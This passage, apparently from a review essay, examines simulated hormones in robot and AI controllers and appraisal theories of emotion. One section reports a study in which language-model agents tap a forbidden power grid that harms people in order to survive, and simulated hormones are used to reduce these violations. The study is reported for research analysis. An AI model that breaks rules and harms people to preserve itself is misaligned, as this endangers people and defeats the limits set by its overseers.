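One possible advantage of a hormone is that it can adjust many connections with few parameters. If every connection is equally sensitive to it, the hormone adds three parameters to a controller (a release rate, a decay constant and a sensitivity), whether it acts on ten connections or a thousand. A designer can set three parameters by trial and error, and a learning process has fewer values to search through. A trained network could also develop a single shared memory signal, but it isn't guaranteed to.

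A hormone also leaves the original behaviour intact, so the network works exactly as before once the hormone has faded. A robot that retrains its weights to cope with rough ground may drive worse when it returns to a smooth floor. Any temporary adjustment to the controller's settings would have the same advantage over retraining.

Finally, a person can inspect a hormone. It has a known cause and known targets, so a plot of its level can help explain why a robot slowed down. A memory spread across hundreds of trained neurons is much harder to interpret.

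To test these advantages, researchers need to compare a hormone with an equally well-tuned alternative. Experiments so far have done little of this. Neal and Timmis tried only one fixed hormone level, and Lones and colleagues tried only one fixed sensitivity. Lewis and Cañamero tried several fixed levels, and the changing hormone did not beat the best of them.

### Switching between two evolved networks

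In *Towards the Evolution of an Artificial Homeostatic System*, Moioli, Vargas and colleagues used a hormone to coordinate two neural networks on a Khepera, a wheeled robot 7 centimetres across. One network explored while avoiding collisions, and the other drove towards a light that stood for a charger. A genetic algorithm, which keeps and mutates the better candidates in a population, evolved each network separately over at most 50 generations.

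At each step, the robot's "desire to recharge" rises by a thousandth of its remaining distance to 100, so it takes about 1,390 steps to go from 0 to its threshold of 75. The gland then releases hormone, and a high hormone level switches control to the light-seeking network. Reaching the light resets the desire to zero, which stops the release. The hormone level then halves about every 49 steps, and the robot goes back to exploring.

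The robot alternated between the two tasks as intended, first in simulation and then in a real arena, where the evolved networks needed no adjustment. However, Moioli and colleagues did not compare the hormone with another way of switching. A plain rule that started the search for light when the desire reached 75 and ended it when the robot reached the light would produce much the same alternation, without the lag from the hormone's decay. They also set the hormone's parameters by hand, so the experiment does not show that evolution would select for hormones.

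Neurons in these networks can release simulated gases, modelled on nitric oxide in the brain, that make other neurons respond more or less strongly. Moioli and colleagues cite earlier studies in which networks of this kind evolved faster and controlled robots better than conventional ones. If those results hold, chemical-style modulation can make a good controller easier to find, even though a conventional network could represent the same behaviour. However, this evidence concerns the gases inside each network, not the hormone that switches between networks.

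### Slowing down on rough ground

Teerakittikul (2013) measured the effect of a hormone over many more runs in *Artificial Hormone Network for Adaptable Robots*. A simulated four-wheeled robot had to reach a target across uneven wooden blocks without tipping over. The gland measured how much the robot's pitch had varied over its last ten readings. The hormone then reduced forward and turning speed by up to 90 per cent, whichever behaviour was in control.

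Teerakittikul tested 16 combinations of release rate and decay constant, along with a robot without the hormone. Each version had 100 runs of up to 15 minutes. The table shows the robot without the hormone and four of the combinations.

| Release rate | Decay constant | Reached target | Tipped over | Ran out of time | Average time to target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hormone | – | 63 | 37 | 0 | 168 seconds |
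| 0.3 | 0.5 | 77 | 23 | 0 | 183 seconds |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 69 | 31 | 0 | 186 seconds |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 74 | 25 | 1 | 241 seconds |
| 1.0 | 0.9 | 45 | 17 | 38 | 467 seconds |

The best combination reached the target 14 more times than the robot without the hormone, but the best of 16 results is probably partly luck. The average across all 16 was 67. A later experiment was a fairer test because it used the best combination's release rate and decay constant in new runs. The robot reached the target 72 times out of 100 with hormones and 55 times without them, so the benefit appears to be real.

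The benefit may not require a hormone. Teerakittikul did not test two alternatives without one that might have gained much of the same advantage. The first is a robot that always drives somewhat slower, since the existing controller made the robot retreat from steep slopes but allowed steeper ones when it was driving slowly. The second is a robot that adjusts its speed directly to the variation in pitch, since measuring that variation over ten readings already provides a short memory.

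### Coping with a broken sensor

The later experiment also included a fault that kept the pitch sensor at zero, and the robot had two more glands to deal with it. One released a "Pitch-Conflict" hormone when the pitch sensor disagreed with an infrared sensor that looked at the ground ahead. If this hormone rose above 0.85, it shut off the original gland and switched on the other new gland, which measured roughness with the infrared sensor. When the pitch sensor failed, the robot reached the target in 55 of 100 runs with the hormones and 30 without them.

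This network is easy to inspect. In one run, the sensor failed after 9 seconds, the conflict hormone crossed its threshold at about 12 seconds, and the infrared gland took over. The hormone builds up slowly, so a brief disagreement doesn't trigger the switch, but a counter that waited for several disagreements would have the same effect. Teerakittikul acknowledges that the network resembles the backup channels in safety-critical systems. His comparison shows that the robot benefits from a backup, but not that a hormone is the best way to control that backup.

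### A designed network against an evolved one

Teerakittikul also tested whether a program could design a hormone network. The fault this time was a rear wheel that stopped responding to commands but still spun freely. He had designed one network by hand to detect unwanted turning and adjust the wheel speeds. An evolutionary program then built others from the same kinds of parts, in 40 runs of 500 generations each.

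The best evolved network outperformed the hand-designed one, including in tests with the target in five new positions. The table gives average times to reach the target from the best run of each version.

| Condition | No hormones | Designed by hand | Evolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right rear wheel fails | 17.6 seconds | 10.5 seconds | 5.4 seconds |
| Left rear wheel fails | 17.7 seconds | 10.6 seconds | 7.0 seconds |
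| No fault | 8.0 seconds | 8.1 seconds | 5.2 seconds |

The evolved network seems to have done more than compensate for faults, because it cut the time by 35 per cent even when there were no faults (last row). Its 51 active parts had too many connections for Teerakittikul to understand from a diagram, so he looked at its outputs. Only three of the eight changed. They rose to a certain level and sped up both front wheels and the left rear wheel.

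This made the robot curve to the right, and its main controller corrected the course with left turns. If the right rear wheel failed, little changed because the network had not been speeding it up. If the left rear wheel failed, one faster wheel remained on each side and the robot drove straight. Three fixed speed increases might have worked just as well, but Teerakittikul did not test them.

The hand-designed network is better evidence for hormones that respond to a fault, since it helped when a wheel failed and made almost no difference otherwise. The evolved network also shows that hormones are easy to inspect only when there are few of them and a designer has given each a clear purpose.

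### One dopamine level for a whole robot

In *Simulated Dopamine Modulation of a Neurorobotic Model of the Basal Ganglia*, Prescott and colleagues (2024) examined how far a single number can change a robot's behaviour. They equipped a gripper-fitted Khepera robot with a model of the basal ganglia and placed it in an arena based on experiments with hungry rats. The robot had to find a wall while its simulated fear was high. As its hunger grew, it had to pick up a foil-covered cylinder and carry it to a lit corner.

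The dopamine level, *λ*, scales the input weights of two groups of simulated neurons. It multiplies the weights by 1 + *λ* in the group that helps release actions and by 1 − *λ* in the group that helps hold them back. Raising *λ* therefore makes it easier for any action to reach the motors.

Unlike an artificial hormone, this dopamine has no gland and does not decay, because the experimenters fixed its level for each trial. The ordinary neurons are "leaky integrators" that build up input and gradually lose it. The model thus has a hormone's slow decay in its neurons and a hormone's broad effect in its dopamine.

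Prescott and colleagues tested 18 levels of dopamine in 116 trials. All 30 trials at levels from 0.20 to 0.28 succeeded. At levels of 0.12 and below, the robot moved slowly and every trial failed. At the lowest level, it stood still for an average of 38 seconds in a two-minute trial, despite having reason to move. At high levels, several actions reached the motors at once, and the robot often failed to grasp the cylinder. Every trial at the highest level, 0.46, failed.

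These results support the claim that one signal can usefully affect many parts of a controller, and a fairly wide range of dopamine levels worked. They also suggest that a robot might need to change the level as it runs. At 0.15, the robot tended to succeed if it found a cylinder late, when hunger had strengthened the urge to pick it up. At 0.40 and 0.43, it tended to succeed if it found one early. A dopamine level that fell as hunger rose might therefore work better than any fixed level outside the reliable range, but Prescott and colleagues did not test this.

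They ran 90 further trials in which only the winning action could reach the motors. At dopamine levels of 0.40 and 0.43, the robot went through an average of 9 bouts of behaviour before completing its first foraging sequence, compared with 21 in the standard model. Interference from losing actions was therefore the main cause of the extra switching. The trials did not compare dopamine with another method of adjusting the controller.

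### Learning from a falling deficit

A designer who uses a hormone decides in advance how need or danger should change behaviour. In homeostatic reinforcement learning, which Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin introduced in 2011, the agent learns this from experience. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) gives their definition of reward as:

reward = *k* × (*D* before − *D* after)

Here *k* is a positive constant, and the drive *D* measures how far the agent's internal state is from its ideal. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a review of the framework, argues that it lets agents learn complex survival strategies.

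With two deficits, *d*₁ and *d*₂, one natural choice for the drive is the straight-line distance √(*d*₁² + *d*₂²). A hungrier robot then gets more reward from the same amount of food. If the temperature deficit is 0.6, reducing the energy deficit from 0.5 to 0.4 earns about two and a half times as much reward as reducing it from 0.2 to 0.1. The robot also gains nothing by letting its energy fall before eating, because the penalty for the rising deficit cancels the later reward.

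The Lego robot that was standing on food when a rival appeared shows how this differs from a hormone. The table uses the rates from Avila-García and Cañamero's arena, with *k* set to 1 and an assumed ten steps for the robot to find heat.

| Choice | Energy deficit | Temperature deficit | Drive | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.781 | – |
| Feed for 10 steps | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.746 | 0.035 |
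| Search for 10 steps | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.809 | −0.028 |
| Feed for 20 steps | 0.30 | 0.66 | 0.725 | 0.056 |
| Search for 10 steps, then warm up for 10 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.757 | 0.024 |

Over 20 steps, feeding earns more than leaving, and a learning robot could discover this by trying both. The robot with the competition hormone also stays.

When a rival comes partly into view, the hormone makes the robot leave at once, even if it has never met a rival. The rewards in the table have not changed for the learning robot, so it will learn to leave only if it can perceive the rival and has found that rivals tend to push it off the food.

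The hormone therefore provides a quick response that needs no training, but how well the response works depends on how accurate the designer's assumption about rivals is. If rivals are harmless, the learning robot can keep eating, while the hormone-controlled robot leaves its food unnecessarily. But a robot that learns by trial and error can die before it has learned enough.

A robot could both learn from changes in its deficits and use a hormone to adjust how it acts or learns. *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) proposes a related design, in which internal variables limit what an agent does, contribute to its reward and affect how much it explores.

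### Hormone-like variables in learned controllers

*Emotion-Inspired Learning Signals (EILS)* (2025) applies the idea to proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard method for training agents by reinforcement. A "stress" variable raises the learning rate:

learning rate = base rate × (1 + *λ* × tanh(stress))

The tanh function cannot exceed 1, so with *λ* at 1 even extreme stress can only double the rate. This *λ* is unrelated to the dopamine level. A "confidence" variable makes updates more cautious when the agent is performing well. Unlike most robot hormones, which regulate behavior, these variables regulate learning. Engineers already adjust learning rates automatically, so the relevant baseline is a well-tuned schedule without emotional names.

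*Survival at Any Cost?* is one of the few papers to directly compare simulated hormones with a simpler alternative. Four agents, all copies of a language model, have to survive 13 turns on limited power. They can draw on a shared battery or tap a forbidden grid, which gives them plenty of power but harms people. Tapping the grid raises an agent's simulated cortisol, and while the level is high, the program adds a sentence about guilt to the agent's prompt. An "endorphin" level works the same way for cooperation.

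With Gemini 2.0 Flash and scarce power, violations fell from 69 per 100 agent turns without regulation to 15 with it. But the unregulated agents had also never received a message about guilt, so a fairer comparison is with agents whose prompts included similar statements about guilt and satisfaction from the start. The table gives the average number of violations per simulation, over ten simulations for each condition.

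| Model and power supply | Statements in prompt | Hormones | Hormones and memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, high | 2.7 | 4.8 | 3.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, medium | 7.3 | 6.5 | 4.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, low | 8.5 | 8.2 | 5.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, high | 1.8 | 3.6 | 0.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, medium | 5.7 | 5.7 | 1.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, low | 20.8 | 6.9 | 3.9 |

Hormones alone were clearly better than the fixed statements in only one of the six cases, Qwen with little power, and clearly worse in one, Gemini with plenty of power. In the other four, the differences were small compared with the variation between simulations.

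Timing may explain the one large benefit. Agents that knew about the guilt in advance sometimes planned to break the rule and make up for it later, while the hormone's message arrived only after the violation. A timer could deliver that message just as well. *Survival at Any Cost?* describes a decay rate chosen so that cortisol's effect lasts about three turns, which is much like showing the message for three turns after each violation.

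Adding a written memory of each violation reduced violations in all six cases. This counts against the idea that the fading signal was the useful part, because a written record does not fade. The experiment did not include agents with a written record but no hormones.

*Every 28 Days the AI Dreams of Soft Skin and Burning Stars* (Levinson and Agostino, 2025) also describes putting hormones into prompts, but these hormones followed simulated daily and menstrual cycles instead of responding to events. The cycles changed the emotional wording of the prompts; for example, sad words were most common in the menstrual phase. But the models' scores on four standard tests of knowledge and reasoning did not differ significantly between phases or hormone levels. Levinson and Agostino see a consistent pattern in the small differences, but their results do not rule out chance.

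*A Hormone-Inspired Emotion Layer for Transformer Language Models (HELT)* (Reda and El-Metwally, 2026) adds six values, with names such as dopamine and cortisol, to T5-small, a language model with about 60 million parameters. The values multiply the model's internal signals by 1 plus a small adjustment, much like the corrected receptor formula. They act broadly, as a hormone does, but the model computes them afresh from each input, so nothing carries over from one message to the next.

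Fifteen people compared replies to 50 prompts and preferred the hormone model to a standard T5 77 per cent of the time. For emotional appropriateness, they rated the hormone model's replies 4.12 out of 5 and the standard T5's 2.73. The hormone model was also trained on 150 dialogues written in five emotional tones, so these results isolate the effect of the hormones only if the standard T5 had the same training.

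The model predicted hormone values to within 0.15 of their targets about 85 per cent of the time. Each of the five tones had one fixed set of targets, so this score mostly measures how well the model recognised the tone. Reda and El-Metwally also expanded the 150 dialogues tenfold before dividing them into training and test sets, so versions of the same dialogue could appear in both. The score would then overstate how well the model performs on new conversations.

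*S-AI-Recursive* proposes using hormones called "Clarifine" and "Confusionin" to control whether a reasoning program continues, works harder or commits to an answer. An ordinary confidence score could do the same, so the hormones would have to outperform a well-tuned stopping rule to justify the added complexity.

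## Whether hormones replace appraisal

A robot could also respond to danger by working out what an event means for it. Psychologists call this appraisal, and appraisal theorists hold that it determines which emotion a person has. If they are right, a fading simulated hormone level labelled "fear" leaves out much of what fear involves. The neuroscientist Jean-Marc Fellous instead locates emotion in the chemical signals that change how the brain works. Some artificial glands already perform a crude appraisal, so the two positions conflict less than they seem to.

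### How an appraisal model works

The textbook chapter *Cognitive Appraisal Theory* explains the psychologist Klaus Scherer's version of the theory, in which a person evaluates an event through four checks. In order, these are relevance (whether the event matters), implication (whether it helps or hinders the person's goals, called its conduciveness), coping (whether they can deal with it), and normative significance (whether it fits their standards). Each check contains narrower questions with answers that vary by degree, and the full pattern of answers determines the emotion and its intensity.

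Suppose a cyclist finds that someone has taken her front wheel. The loss matters to her and stops her riding home. If she has no other way home, she may be anxious. If she knows who took the wheel and can confront them, she is more likely to be angry. If she borrowed the bicycle from a friend and forgot to lock it, she may feel guilty.

*EMA* (Marsella and Gratch, 2009) describes a computer model of appraisal. The program represents what an agent believes, wants and intends, and uses planning methods to infer what may follow from an event. A single automatic process then scores this interpretation. Marsella and Gratch argue that scoring is always quick, though the reasoning that updates the interpretation may take time. They therefore reject the common idea that people have separate fast and slow kinds of appraisal. Gratch and Marsella (2004) pair appraisal with coping, by which they mean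 the process that guides the agent's response.

### A predator leaves

The prey robot from the Lego experiments shows how the two designs differ. Its hormone rises when it sees the predator and makes it perceive damage it has not suffered. An appraisal robot could instead calculate a threat score. A much simplified version would be:

threat = harm × probability of attack × (1 − coping)

All quantities lie between 0 and 1. Coping is the robot's estimate of how well it could escape. The table covers the case where an attack would do the maximum harm, coping is 0.25, and the hormone was at its cap when the predator went out of sight.

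| Situation | Probability of attack | Appraised threat | False damage reading from the hormone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predator in view | 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Went behind a box 5 seconds ago | 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| Went behind a box a minute ago | 0.6 | 0.45 | Below 0.01 |
| Left through a gate, which closed 5 seconds ago | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |

The hormone level depends only on how much of the predator the robot has seen and how long ago, so it is too high when the predator has gone for good and too low when the predator is still waiting behind the box. The appraisal robot gets both cases right if it can recognise a closed gate, remember a hidden predator and estimate the chance of an attack. If it mistakes an open gate for a closed one, it stops being cautious at once, while the hormone would have kept it cautious for a few more seconds.

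The appraisal robot can also treat the predator's departure as a separate event. Since the departure matters to the robot and helps it survive, the pattern of scores could produce relief. The hormonal robot has no equivalent, because its false damage reading fades in the same way whether the predator has left or has only moved out of the sensor's narrow field of view.

### Emotions as patterns of neuromodulation

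Fellous (2004) argues in *From Human Emotions to Robot Emotions* that one of the main functions of emotions is to communicate simple information that has a large effect. A scream conveys almost nothing about the cause of the alarm, but it changes what listeners do next. Neuromodulators such as noradrenaline and serotonin work in a similar way inside the brain. Their diffuse release carries little detail, but it can change how readily neurons fire across many regions.

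Each neuron has its own mix of receptors, so the same release affects different circuits differently. Fellous proposes that an emotion is a changing pattern of such effects across the brain. Named emotions such as fear are attractors, patterns that the brain tends to settle into and that then remain fairly stable. The brain can also be between attractors, as when someone feels slightly angry and slightly sad. Fellous suggests that a useless emotion, such as rage in a traffic jam, may occur when a stimulus happens to push the brain into a pattern that evolved for other situations.

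Under the usual gland equation, a single artificial hormone with constant input has only one attractor, a steady level that it settles to from any starting point. Two hormones that suppress each other can have more than one. Suppose each has a decay constant of 0.9, and each gland releases 1 unit per step unless the other hormone is above 5. If hormone A is at 10 and hormone B is at 0, they stay there, and the same is true if the levels are swapped.

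An event that adds 8 units of B has only a passing effect, because B falls below 5 before A does and A's gland starts up again. If the event adds 12 units, A falls below 5 first, and the system settles with B at 10 and A near 0. This new state persists after the event ends, until something else disturbs it. A lasting state like this is closer to Fellous's idea of an emotion than a hormone level that fades slowly.

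The theory remains a proposal. Fellous first stated it in full in *The Neuromodulatory Basis of Emotion* (1999), where he admitted that he had no evidence that describing emotions this way would be useful. He also acknowledged that the patterns might vary too much to identify an emotional state.

The physicist Claudius Gros accepts that neuromodulators and emotions are closely linked but denies that they are identical. In *Emotions, diffusive emotional control and the motivational problem for autonomous cognitive systems* (2009), he argues that diffuse control becomes emotional only when it is coupled to reward signals for learning. For instance, an angry person tries to become less angry, and success reinforces whatever worked. The prey robot would not meet this condition because it does not learn, whereas Gadanho and Hallam's robot used its emotions to score its behaviour. Gros calls the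 coupling a working hypothesis and notes that it has no direct clinical support.

### Four rules for robot designers

Fellous derives four rules from his theory, although he points out that he is not a roboticist. One is that a robot should not have a separate module that computes an emotional value. He argues that the brain has no such centre, and that no known set of areas could be removed to eliminate fear while leaving everything else intact. The amygdala is heavily involved in fear, but it also has other functions, and fear involves many other regions.

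Another rule is that emotions should not result only from cognitive evaluation. Fellous considers it almost certain that some emotions arise without it. He also points to drugs such as Prozac, which act on serotonin and can change a person's emotional state even when their circumstances stay the same. This is good evidence that chemistry can influence emotion directly, but it does not exclude appraisal, because the drug might also change how the person evaluates those circumstances.

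Fellous also warns against building emotions by blending a preset list of basic ones, because this assumes the basic emotions are independent. His remaining rule is that emotions should have their own dynamics over time and should interact. Fear on a roller coaster, for example, may weaken by the end of the ride even though the curves are much the same. Fear can last seconds, a mood days, and love or depression months or years.

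Cañamero lists three of these rules, leaving out the one about blends, and concludes that her group's robots meet them. That is generous to the Lego robots. Neither has a module labelled "fear", and their hormones act on ordinary perception instead of issuing commands. But each has a gland that computes one number from a few inputs, which is close to what Fellous warns against. The robots avoid relying only on cognitive evaluation mainly because they have little cognition. In Fellous's theory, a thought alone can trigger a strong emotion because the cortex has extensive connections to the centres that release neuromodulators, but the Lego robots have no thoughts that could do this.

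The two Lego experiments differ on the rule about time. The prey robot's hormone fades at its own rate, while the published equation for the competition hormone recalculates the level at every step. Neither robot has a second hormone for the first to interact with, but hormones do interact in later systems. In Lones's robot, stress suppresses the release of the curiosity hormone, and in Khan's agents, oxytocin raises the cortisol level they can tolerate.

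Appraisal models can also meet the demand for change over time. Brosch (2013), in *Appraisal Processes in the Construction of Emotion*, replies to critics that most appraisal theorists see emotion as a process in which the underlying evaluations keep changing. Sander, Grandjean and Scherer (2005) aim to explain what triggers an emotion and how the bodily and behavioural responses develop. Scherer (2009), in *Emotions are emergent processes*, calls for computer models based on nonlinear dynamic systems, the same kind of mathematics as Fellous's attractors. The theories differ more clearly over what makes an emotional state persist, since a hormone can outlast the robot's reason for releasing it, while an appraisal lasts as long as the interpretation behind it.

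### A gland can evaluate an event

Appraisal theorists can argue that a robot with hormones still needs appraisal, because some rule must determine when the gland releases the hormone. A good rule relates an event to something that matters to the robot. In the contest over heat and food, for instance, the hormone's release depends on both the sight of a rival and the robot's risk of death. If appraisal means evaluating an event by its bearing on the agent's concerns, applying this rule seems to count as appraising the rival.

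The robot's behaviour supports this reading. It pushes the rival or backs away depending on whether it can sustain a fight, which is roughly what the coping check is for. The definition of appraisal doesn't require the evaluation to be conscious or verbal.

An obvious objection is that this makes the concept of appraisal too broad. A thermostat also responds to a departure from a desired value, but few people would say that it appraises the temperature. If every useful reaction to a signal counts as appraisal, requiring appraisal for emotion excludes very little.

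The objection is reasonable for some glands. Neal and Timmis's gland adds up distances to obstacles, and the prey robot's gland responds to the predator in the same way whether the prey is unhurt or one touch from death. In both cases, the designer judged in advance that the stimulus was dangerous, and the robot only detects it. O'Bryne's graded release is a small step towards appraisal, because it treats a near predator as a greater danger than a distant one.

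The competition gland also responds to the robot's present condition, but it doesn't work out how a rival affects that condition. A rival standing on the heat source is a serious problem for a cold robot, while a rival standing on the food may not matter to it yet. If the rivals are equally visible, the hormone level is the same in both cases. An appraisal model would distinguish them by checking which goal each rival obstructs.

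Fellous himself proposed in a 1999 paper that the brain evaluates a stimulus along three parallel pathways. One is non-cognitive and depends on neuromodulatory mechanisms in the midbrain. Another uses the amygdala and hippocampus to draw on past experience, and the third uses the prefrontal cortex for more cognitive judgements. Scherer likewise holds that appraisal occurs at different levels of processing. Marsella and Gratch would resist dividing appraisal itself in this way, but they could treat a sensor reading as a very simple interpretation for their single appraisal process to score. The dispute is therefore partly about what to call "appraisal".

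### Frijda's four functions

The psychologist Nico Frijda described emotions in terms that fit both approaches. In Cañamero's summary, he gives them four functions:

- to signal that an event is relevant to the agent's concerns
- to detect difficulties in dealing with the event
- to provide goals for overcoming those difficulties, by changing priorities and reallocating resources
- to do all this in parallel for every concern

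Frijda and his colleagues first put these ideas into a computer model based on appraisal and classical artificial intelligence, which works by manipulating explicit symbols. Cañamero used the same functions for Gridland's hormonal creatures. She could do so because Frijda's account specifies what an emotion must accomplish but not how.

Appraisal and hormones can therefore describe the same system at different levels. Appraisal describes what the system must determine about an event, and hormones are one way to carry the result to the rest of the controller. In the Gridland creatures, each emotion had its own triggering conditions, which served as its appraisal, and hormones spread some of its effects. A designer could also feed the threat score from the predator example into a gland. A closed gate would stop the release, but the remaining hormone would protect the robot for a while in case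 it was wrong about the gate.

This does not make every hormonal robot an appraisal system. The competing Lego robot has only part of what Frijda requires for an emotion. It signals relevance crudely and changes its priorities by giving less weight to nearby resources, but it has no plans for overcoming a difficulty and combines its concerns into one risk score instead of tracking them in parallel.

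### What a hormone level leaves out

An appraisal program that only outputs the word "fear" lacks a hormone's persistence, its effects on the body and its influence on perception. Arbib and Fellous make a similar criticism in *Emotions* (2004), arguing that appraisal theory explains which emotion a situation evokes but leaves out the "heat" that biology gives to human emotions. They consider the theory a good basis for robots that need to simulate the appearance of human emotion, but many robots will never need to show emotions to people.

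However, a hormone concentration has no object, whereas people are usually afraid of something or angry with someone. A level of 0.7 contains no record of what caused it. For example, Cañamero's robot could keep pushing a wall because the hormone made it ignore its bumpers whatever it had hit. Khan's agents respond differently to particular partners, but separate bond values identify the partner, and oxytocin only changes how much that bond counts.

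Hormone levels also do not represent causes or blame. Fellous describes someone who is frightened by a Halloween prank, then angry with the pranksters, and finally ashamed of being angry with neighbourhood children. Hormones could intensify all three states and help one influence the next. But the person has to identify who was responsible before fear can turn to anger, and has to judge that anger to feel ashamed of it. Fellous says that guilt and shame need a sense of self that includes the ability to evaluate one's own states.

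Giving each emotion its own hormone would not solve this problem. A "guilt" hormone could rise whenever a robot broke a rule, but some other part of the program would have to determine that the robot was responsible and that the act was wrong. In *Survival at Any Cost?*, for example, the program has to detect the violation before it can raise an agent's simulated cortisol.

### Function, chemistry and architecture

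Arbib and Fellous argue that the study of robot emotions must separate function from chemistry. Robots have no biological neuromodulators, and their needs differ from those of animals. Robots are built in factories and most will have a reliable power supply, so their tasks will matter more than feeding or mating. Designers should therefore look for principles that do not depend on an animal's materials or evolutionary history. Signals broadcast on a large scale, with specific local effects, could serve the function of neuromodulation. Arbib and Fellous cite the competing Lego robots as an example.

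On this view, calling a variable "cortisol" adds nothing unless the variable does something comparable to what cortisol does. The view also weakens the complaint that appraisal programs lack "heat". If chemistry is not essential, an appraisal program could gain the functional part of that heat by letting its scores alter movement, perception and memory for a while, which would give it something very like an artificial hormone.

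In *The Architectural Basis of Affective States and Processes* (2005), the philosophers Aaron Sloman, Ron Chrisley and Matthias Scheutz object to looking for a dedicated emotion mechanism. They argue that emotions arise from how an architecture's parts interact, so different architectures support different kinds of emotion. Sloman's scheme has three kinds of process. Reactive processes respond immediately, deliberative ones compare possible futures, and "meta-management" monitors and controls the agent's own thinking. An alarm system can rapidly redirect all three.

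A reactive robot could be startled by a predator, but it would need deliberation to fear one it has not yet met. It would also need to monitor its own thoughts before it could struggle to stop thinking about the predator. Adding more hormone to the prey robot would give it neither ability. Arbib and Fellous compare neuromodulation to Sloman's alarm because both are simple signals with wide effects, but an alarm can change only processes the architecture already has.

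The Lego experiments fit this objection well. The competition hormone produced the change in behaviour that looked like "aggression" by suppressing the robot's avoidance reflex, so it could not have had that effect in a robot without the reflex. Appraisal depends just as much on the rest of the controller, because a threat score that no other part used would not make the robot move away from a predator.

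## Whether the robot's inner body must be real

In most of the robots described so far, the inner body exists only in software. The "energy" of the Nao and the Koala, for example, was a counter, while each robot's battery ran down at its own rate. When one of these robots "died", the run ended, and the experimenters could start another with the same undamaged machine.

Whether the robot's inner body is real hardly matters for the claim that hormones improve behaviour, because an experimenter can judge the robot's decisions equally well whether its energy level comes from a battery or a software counter. It matters much more for the claim that a robot could feel. Some theorists hold that feeling depends on having a body that can really fail, and others that it depends on being alive. If either group is right, better artificial hormones would not be enough to make a robot feel.

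### A robot that senses its own heat

The WAMOEBA robots, which Shigeki Sugano, Tetsuya Ogata and their colleagues built at Waseda University in Japan, regulate their actual hardware. According to Waseda University's *WAMOEBA Group*, WAMOEBA-2 measures its battery's voltage and current and the temperatures of its circuits and motors. The controller converts each reading and its rate of change into a danger score on a common scale. The score for voltage is low near full charge, rises steeply as the voltage approaches the minimum the computer needs, and also rises if the battery overcharges. The robot's overall danger is the highest of these scores, so a full battery cannot offset an overheating motor, as it could in an average like Lones's comfort level.

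Four hormones, R-endorphin, R-adrenaline, R-noradrenaline and R-dopamine, respond to the level of danger and to its rises and falls, then fade. R-endorphin raises the pitch of the robot's voice, for example, and R-adrenaline speeds up its cooling fan. If the motors heat up while the robot is exploring, the robot reduces their output and sends the spare current to the fan. To an onlooker, it may seem tired and sweaty.

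The comparison with sweating is fairly good, because the fan cools the machine as sweat cools a body. The Aibo's barking, by contrast, lowered its arousal only if a person responded. Some of the WAMOEBA signals, however, are purely for communication. A later version, described in Waseda University's *Intelligent Machine Lab* (2000), shows its condition through the colour of a monitor and the tone of its voice, neither of which protects the hardware. The readings were real, but designers chose how the robot responded to them, and set its movement parameters by trial and error.

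Ogata and Sugano (2000), in *Emotional Communication between Humans and the Autonomous Robot WAMOEBA-2*, surveyed 126 visitors to a robot exhibition in Tokyo and concluded that people found the robot friendly. A survey of impressions cannot show whether the hormones kept the motors cooler or the battery fuller than a simple thermostat would have. Suga, Kobayashi and colleagues (2008) tested how well a later endocrine model from the same group adapted, but in a simulated world, where a predator drained the robot's battery.

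### A software battery on a real boat

Colin Sauzé and Mark Neal's sailing robots look like another case of real regulation, since a boat that runs out of power drifts. In *A Neuro-Endocrine Inspired Approach to Power Management in Sailing Robots* (2010), Sauzé gave two small boats a hormone that followed the battery level. Neural networks set how far the sail and rudder moved. When the battery held more than about 45 of its 55 watt-hours, the hormone made these movements larger. Below that level, it made them smaller and less frequent.

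In the lake trials, however, this "battery" was a variable in the program, which subtracted a fixed amount for each movement of the sail or rudder and ignored every other use of power. Sauzé multiplied this amount by ten so that the "battery" would run out within a few hours.

He completed six runs at each of four sensitivities to the hormone. The counter took a median of 100 minutes to reach zero with no sensitivity, and 112, 143 and 195 minutes at sensitivities of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. The boats also covered more distance, so slower sailing alone does not explain the longer times. Both effects were significant at the 5 per cent level, but another 18 attempts failed before the counter ran out, because of hardware faults or because a boat got stuck on rocks or in reeds.

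In simulation, the same hormone had extended the boat's sailing time about 13-fold. Sauze and Neal (2013), in *Artificial Endocrine Controller for Power Management in Robotic Systems*, attribute the difference to limitations of the simulation. The simulated boat moved its rudder mainly when it turned at a waypoint. The real boats tended to turn into the wind, and their noisy compasses kept the rudders moving even when the hormone strongly suppressed movement.

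Even the doubling on the lake applies only to the counter, which left out the 3 to 4 watts that each boat's computer and wireless network drew the whole time. Sauzé had also swapped the energy figures for sail and rudder movements by mistake. With the correct figures, about 30 of the 55 watt-hours would have remained at the end of a run. Without the multiplication by ten, the movements would then have used roughly 1.5 watts with no sensitivity to the hormone and 0.8 watts at the highest sensitivity. With the computer and network included, the hormone would have made a real battery last perhaps 15 to 20 per cent longer.

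The same omission affects one of Sauzé's simulations, in which a boat with solar panels had to sail a 100-kilometre course. He ran it five times in each of three months, first with the battery hormone alone and then with a second hormone added that suppressed movement when the sun was low.

| Month | Battery hormone only | With sunlight hormone |
|---|---|---|
| June | Finished in about 50 hours | Finished in about 75 hours |
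| September | Never finished | Finished in 80 to 120 hours |
| December | Never finished | Finished in over 350 hours |

With the second hormone, the boat made no movements at night and drifted up to 2.5 kilometres from its waypoint. Sauzé compares this to sleep, and nobody had programmed it as a separate behaviour. But the sleeping boat could save its charge only because the simulation counted no use of power except movement. The computer on the real boats would have needed 72 to 96 watt-hours a day, and the simulated panels supplied about 41 on a clear day in June and 5 in December. The designer of a simulated body decides which demands it has, and can easily leave out the largest. A small microcontroller, which Sauzé says would use less than 0.1 watts, could make the plan workable again.

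### When the readings are real

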